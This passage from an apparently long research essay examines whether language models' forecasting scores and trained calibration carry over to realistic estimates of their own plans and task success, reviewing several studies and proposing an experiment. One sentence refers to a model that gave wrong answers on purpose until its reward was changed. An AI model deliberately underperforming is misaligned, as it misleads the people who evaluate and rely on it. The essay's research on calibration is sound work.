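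Some of those errors probably came from the answer format. Nel asked each model to answer yes or no, and then to state its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions. But it must often have answered "no", because it was right 65% of the time and only 40% of the events happened. It apparently stated its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, and the scoring treated this as the probability of "yes". A forecasting score can therefore depend on how a model interprets the instructions, which is separate from its ability to predict events and the realism of its plans.

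### Three models side by side

No published study seems to have measured both forecasting scores and plan realism for the same models. The closest comparison uses the three models in the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues.

Metaculus's leaderboard, *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, gives every model the same prompt and sets GPT-4o's skill at zero. Nel's data add a second measure, overconfidence, for two of the models. If GPT-5.2's figures in that data were its confidence in its own answers, it was overconfident by 14.8 percentage points, with an average confidence of 80.1% and an accuracy of 65.3%.

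| Model | Metaculus score (higher is better) | Overconfidence on Kalshi questions | Overconfidence on coding tasks, before the work | Overconfidence on coding tasks, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.5 | 5 points | 37 points | 34 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.0 | Not tested | 77 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.4 | 15 points | 35 points | 38 points |

Claude was the best forecaster of the three models and the least overconfident about coding after the work. Before the work, GPT was the least overconfident, despite having the lowest forecasting score. Gemini forecast almost as well as Claude but was much more overconfident about coding both before and after the work. Claude's and GPT's overconfidence differed by about ten points on Kalshi questions, but by only two to four points on coding tasks.

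These figures can't show whether better forecasters are generally more realistic. With only three models, one unusual result can decide the pattern. Each actual success rate comes from 100 tasks and has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the gaps between Claude and GPT could be due to chance. The two sources also tested different versions and set-ups. Kaddour and colleagues used a coding version of GPT-5.2, while Metaculus ran the general one at a high reasoning setting and gave its models current news. Gemini completed the fewest coding tasks, so it had the most room to be overconfident.

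The comparison does show that a model can forecast outside events well and still misjudge its own chances of success. Gemini scored close to the best model on outside events, yet before starting coding tasks that it usually failed, it predicted that it would almost certainly succeed. Anyone who had trusted those predictions because of its forecasting score would have been badly misled.

### What a proper comparison would need

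Researchers should give many models the same forecasting questions and planning tasks, and control what each model can read. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave every model the same news and market prices, so that differences in search skill didn't affect the ranking. A study of plans could give every model the same project documents.

Luck would still make the relation look weaker than it is. Test reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models instead of chance. (It is unrelated to the reliability term in the Brier score.) Random errors in the two tests shrink the correlation between them:

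observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and plan realism is 0.6, and the tests' reliabilities are 0.7 for forecasting and 0.5 for planning, where results are expensive to collect. The observed correlation would be about 0.35. In a study of 16 models, the 95% interval around it would run from about −0.17 to 0.72, which is consistent with either no relation or a strong one. A study would need about 60 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the relation.

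Sixty models may be hard to find, but researchers could use fewer if they made each measurement more reliable. With about four times as many forecasting questions and nine times as many planning tasks, both reliabilities would rise to 0.9. The expected correlation would then be 0.54, and about 25 models would be enough. Forecasting scores may already be fairly reliable across a wide range of models. Dominus cites an analysis by the institute in which rankings on market questions had stability figures of 0.8 to 0.9 after 50 days. Adding planning tasks is therefore more urgent than adding forecasting questions.

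A clear correlation would still need an explanation, because general ability could produce it. Suppose forecasting scores correlate 0.5 with plan realism and 0.8 with general ability, and plan realism correlates 0.6 with general ability. The correlation that remains between forecasting and planning among models of equal ability is

(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = 0.02 / 0.48 = 0.04

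A buyer could use the forecasting score to choose a model, but a general benchmark would work better because it correlates more strongly with plan realism, at 0.6.

This adjustment removes too little if the benchmark is an imperfect measure of general ability. With a benchmark reliability of 0.8, the same example would leave a correlation of about 0.20, and researchers might wrongly conclude that forecasting had a special link to planning. The adjustment could also remove too much, because judging uncertain events may be part of general ability. Holding ability constant would then discard some of the skill that forecasting tests are supposed to measure.

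Comparing only leading models would avoid large differences in ability, but their forecasting scores are too close together to tell the models apart reliably. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same prompt. The twelve best had average scores from 5.9 to 11.3, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The typical standard error of one bot's average was about 1.8 points, so luck alone could explain the differences. Picking the top twelve narrows the range, but someone choosing among the leading models faces the same narrow range.

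Suppose forecasting skill varies only half as much among leading models as in the wider group. The true correlation then falls from 0.6 to 0.35, because smaller differences in skill have less effect on the plans. The tests also become less reliable, because luck affects scores as much as before while the models differ less.

| Models compared | True correlation | Reliability of forecasting test | Reliability of planning test | Expected correlation | Models needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
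|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | About 60 |
| Wide range, many more questions and tasks | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 | About 25 |
| Half the variation in forecasting skill | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.14 | About 410 |

Fewer than 410 leading models exist. Adding older and weaker ones would widen the range of forecasting scores, but it would also widen the range of general ability, which could then explain the result. It would be most useful to compare models of similar general ability that differ greatly in forecasting. Such models are rare on public leaderboards, but researchers can create them by training copies of one model to forecast better. They can then check whether the copies' plans improve.

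## Training experiments: whether learned calibration carries over

Suppose researchers train a copy of a model on resolved forecasting questions, and its estimates for software migrations also become more realistic. The copy has the same size and pretraining data as the original, so the usual differences between strong and weak models can't explain the improvement. Forecasting and planning would have to share something that training can change. A correlation between forecasting and planning scores across existing models can't show this.

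The researchers would also have to check that training hadn't just made the copy better at everything. Even after a negative result, models with better forecasting scores could still tend to make more realistic plans if both skills depend on general ability.

### From news questions to exam questions

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that learned calibration carries over. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions with short answers, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Over 40% of the questions they first selected contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the forecasts worse. They rewrote or removed the faulty questions, which left 52,183.

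The small model Qwen3-8B read up to five extracts from older news articles, answered each question and stated the probability *q* that its answer was right. The reward was

2 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer
−*q*² for a wrong answer

A right answer earns one point for accuracy, and the rest of its reward is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, which gives *p* + *p*². Without the accuracy point it would be *p*², the same as under the reward that stopped Tan and colleagues' model from giving wrong answers on purpose. But that reward gave the model little reason to guess at hard questions, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earned only 0.01 on average. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the accuracy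 point raised the value of the same guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

The final model, which also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, had a better Brier score on 302 new questions than an OpenAI model about 15 times its size. Its calibration also improved on three tests that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). It had no articles to read in these tests, so better use of news can't explain the improvement.

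### What the model may have learned

A model could become better calibrated on many tests just by learning to give lower confidence. Suppose it gets 40% of exam questions right and gives 80% confidence for every answer. If training on difficult news questions lowers that to 50%, its calibration error falls from 40 points to 10, although it has learned nothing about which answers are right. On an easier exam where it gets 85% right, the same change would raise the error from 5 points to 35.

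The news questions were difficult. In a smaller experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 19% of such questions correctly before training and 22% after. Lowering confidence across the board would also help overconfident agents, but it wouldn't help a manager choose between two plans.

Question format also affects how well training carries over. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on 20,000 open-ended questions, it improved on open-ended questions but not on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training only on 20,000 yes-or-no questions barely improved its performance on open-ended ones. They got the best balance by mixing the two.

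Calibration carried over from news to science exams but not from one kind of news question to another. One possible explanation is that on the exam questions and the open-ended news questions, the model rates its confidence in an answer it has just given, while on a yes-or-no question it estimates how likely an event is. "Will this migration finish in six weeks?" is a yes-or-no question about an event, so the improvement on exams may be weaker evidence about plans than it seems.

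Plans also need estimates that the training questions didn't cover. Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numerical answers, and about 65% of the remaining answers were names of people or places. The open-ended questions therefore gave the model no practice at estimating weeks or dollars.

Training made the model somewhat more consistent when combining probabilities. Chandak and colleagues repeated Paleka and colleagues' checks before and after training, using the same betting measure. Violations of the rule for chaining two events fell by 15%, but violations of the three-event rule fell by only 3%. Forecasts for an event and its opposite became less consistent, and violations rose by 46%. A long plan depends on chaining more than three events, and training seems to have helped less with longer chains.

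Calibration doesn't always carry over, even from one set of forecasting questions to another. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that standard statistical corrections developed on one set of questions made calibration worse when applied to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The paper's new correction method did carry over. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note that models trained for forecasting can be accurate but poorly calibrated.

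### Training an agent on its own outcomes

A more direct approach is to train an agent's estimates on what happened when it tried. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara used three simulated settings: household chores (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At every step, the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose an action and stated the chance *c* that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward included

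1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is a Brier score turned so that higher is better.

In the first experiments, the model trained on recordings of earlier attempts. Its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on household chores, from 0.58 to 0.72 on text adventures and from 0.46 to 0.85 on shopping, though the shopping test included few successes. The model then trained while doing household chores itself, with four variants of the reward. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and it completed about as many tasks as before.

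Most of that fall in calibration error could come from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would get a Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better), and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054.

The AUROC figures can also mislead, because failed attempts last longer and an agent can score well just by lowering its estimate at each step. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 6% of steps came from successful ones, so failed attempts were about four times as long. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 5 steps and another fails after 20, and in both the agent gives a 90% chance of success at the first step and one percentage point less at each later step. The agent gives both attempts the same chance at any given step, but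 the AUROC over all steps is 0.875 because the failed attempt contributes many late steps with low estimates.

Hathidara therefore compared the agent with a simple step counter, which gives earlier steps a higher score, and examined the first three steps separately. Comparing average confidence between tasks tests whether the agent is less confident on hard tasks, while comparing confidence across attempts at the same task tests whether it is more confident in good attempts than in bad ones.

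| AUROC on household chores | Untrained | Trained (four variants) |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 0.74 | 0.74–0.80 |
| All steps, step counter only | 0.82 | 0.83–0.85 |
| First three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| First three steps, step counter only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First three steps, between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| First three steps, between attempts at one task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| First step, before any feedback | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
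| First step, between attempts at one task | 0.53 | 0.45–0.60 |

The step counter beat every trained agent over all steps, but it was useless in the first three, where all four trained agents did better than the untrained one. Most of this gain came from recognising hard tasks. Training didn't detectably improve the agent's ability to distinguish attempts at the same task, although that comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks for each variant.

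The training method helps explain this. The agent made six attempts at each task, and if all six failed, the reward pushed its confidence down at every step, including the first. From such a task, the agent learns to expect failure but gets no example of a good attempt. In text adventures, early estimates did get better at distinguishing between attempts at the same task, but Hathidara couldn't establish that the calibration reward was the cause.

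Estimates in a plan depend on recognising hard tasks before starting, so the gain at the first step is encouraging. Telling good attempts from bad ones matters more for later decisions, such as whether to abandon a migration in week four. But the improvement might not help a firm choose its projects. If the agent attempted only the half of tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, it would succeed on 35–36% of them with or without training. The untrained agent could already sort tasks well after a little feedback, and training mainly let it sort them sooner.

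### How far agent calibration travels

Other studies train agents on one kind of task and test them on another. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) trained tool-using agents and reduced their calibration error by up to 68%. Calibration also improved on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The paper's AUROC analysis suggests that the agents learned to do more than lower every confidence estimate.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports less encouraging results on discrimination. A separate program estimated an agent's chance of success from features of its run. The test was GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and other tools.

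| Method, tested on GAIA | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the last step only | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Program trained on knowledge tasks | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Program trained on reasoning tasks | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Program trained on GAIA, reduced set of features | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Training on other tasks reduced calibration error by about a third but barely improved discrimination. A program trained on mixed tasks had the lowest calibration error, so variety seems to help. A firm that has completed few migrations might therefore train on other projects to get estimates that are right on average, but it would probably need records of migrations to predict which migrations will fail.

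What a model learns from its own record may not generalize well either. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its own replies to single prompts, its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its predicted and actual rates of behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. In a separate experiment, they trained four models to predict how often they agree with statements, and the training changed how often the models agreed, most of all in Llama. Similarly, training an agent on last year's projects might change its behaviour, so that it learns to predict how it behaved before the training.

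*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent on the gap between the outcome it expected and the verified outcome, and reports that both performance and calibration improved. But an agent that succeeds more often has less room for overconfidence, so testing whether its estimates improved requires holding its performance constant.

### The missing experiment on executed plans

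Training on world events improves forecasts of other world events. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved its Brier score from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179 and reduced its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports that calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.05 on questions like those used in training. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents and also tests them on event questions. No published study seems to have trained a model on world events and then compared its estimates of agents' success, duration or cost with what happened.

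Such an experiment would need three copies of one model. Researchers would train the first on resolved questions about world events, including questions with numerical answers, and the second on the outcomes of tasks that the original model had attempted. Both would get the same number of examples and the same kind of reward. The third would be trained only to give answers in the right format.

All three copies would then estimate the chance of success, working time, cost and results for the same 400 plans. The original model would carry out every plan without seeing the estimates, so differences in the copies' abilities couldn't affect the outcomes. In a second round, each copy would write its own plans, and the original model would carry those out too. This would show whether training also affects which steps a copy leaves out, and whether it gets realistic estimates by proposing easier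 or worse plans.

The researchers should also correct the untrained copy's estimates using its average error on earlier plans. Suppose the untrained copy is overconfident by 35 points and has an AUROC of 0.60. If training on world events cut overconfidence to 10 points but left AUROC at 0.60, a manager could get about the same result by subtracting 25 points from each of the untrained copy's estimates. If AUROC also rose to 0.70, forecasting practice would have taught the model something about which plans work. Comparing the copy trained on world events with the one trained on task outcomes would show how much of the possible improvement came from world events.

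With 400 plans, half of them successful, the experiment would very probably detect a rise in AUROC from 0.65 to 0.75. But each kind of training needs several runs, because chance differences in training also affect AUROC. When Hathidara repeated two set-ups with a different random start, AUROC changed by 0.06 in one and 0.08 in the other.

The cost would be manageable for a small model. Chandak and colleagues' final training run took about 1,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The cost of the short tasks in *AgentTime* suggests that carrying out the plans could easily be more expensive than the training.

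Chandak and colleagues have released their trained model, so researchers could run a simpler pilot without training anything. They could prompt it and the original Qwen3-8B to estimate another agent's chance of success on tasks with known success rates, such as Suvarna and colleagues' command-line tasks. If the trained model's estimates were no better, even after correcting for each model's average error, the full experiment would be much less likely to find that forecasting training makes plans more realistic.
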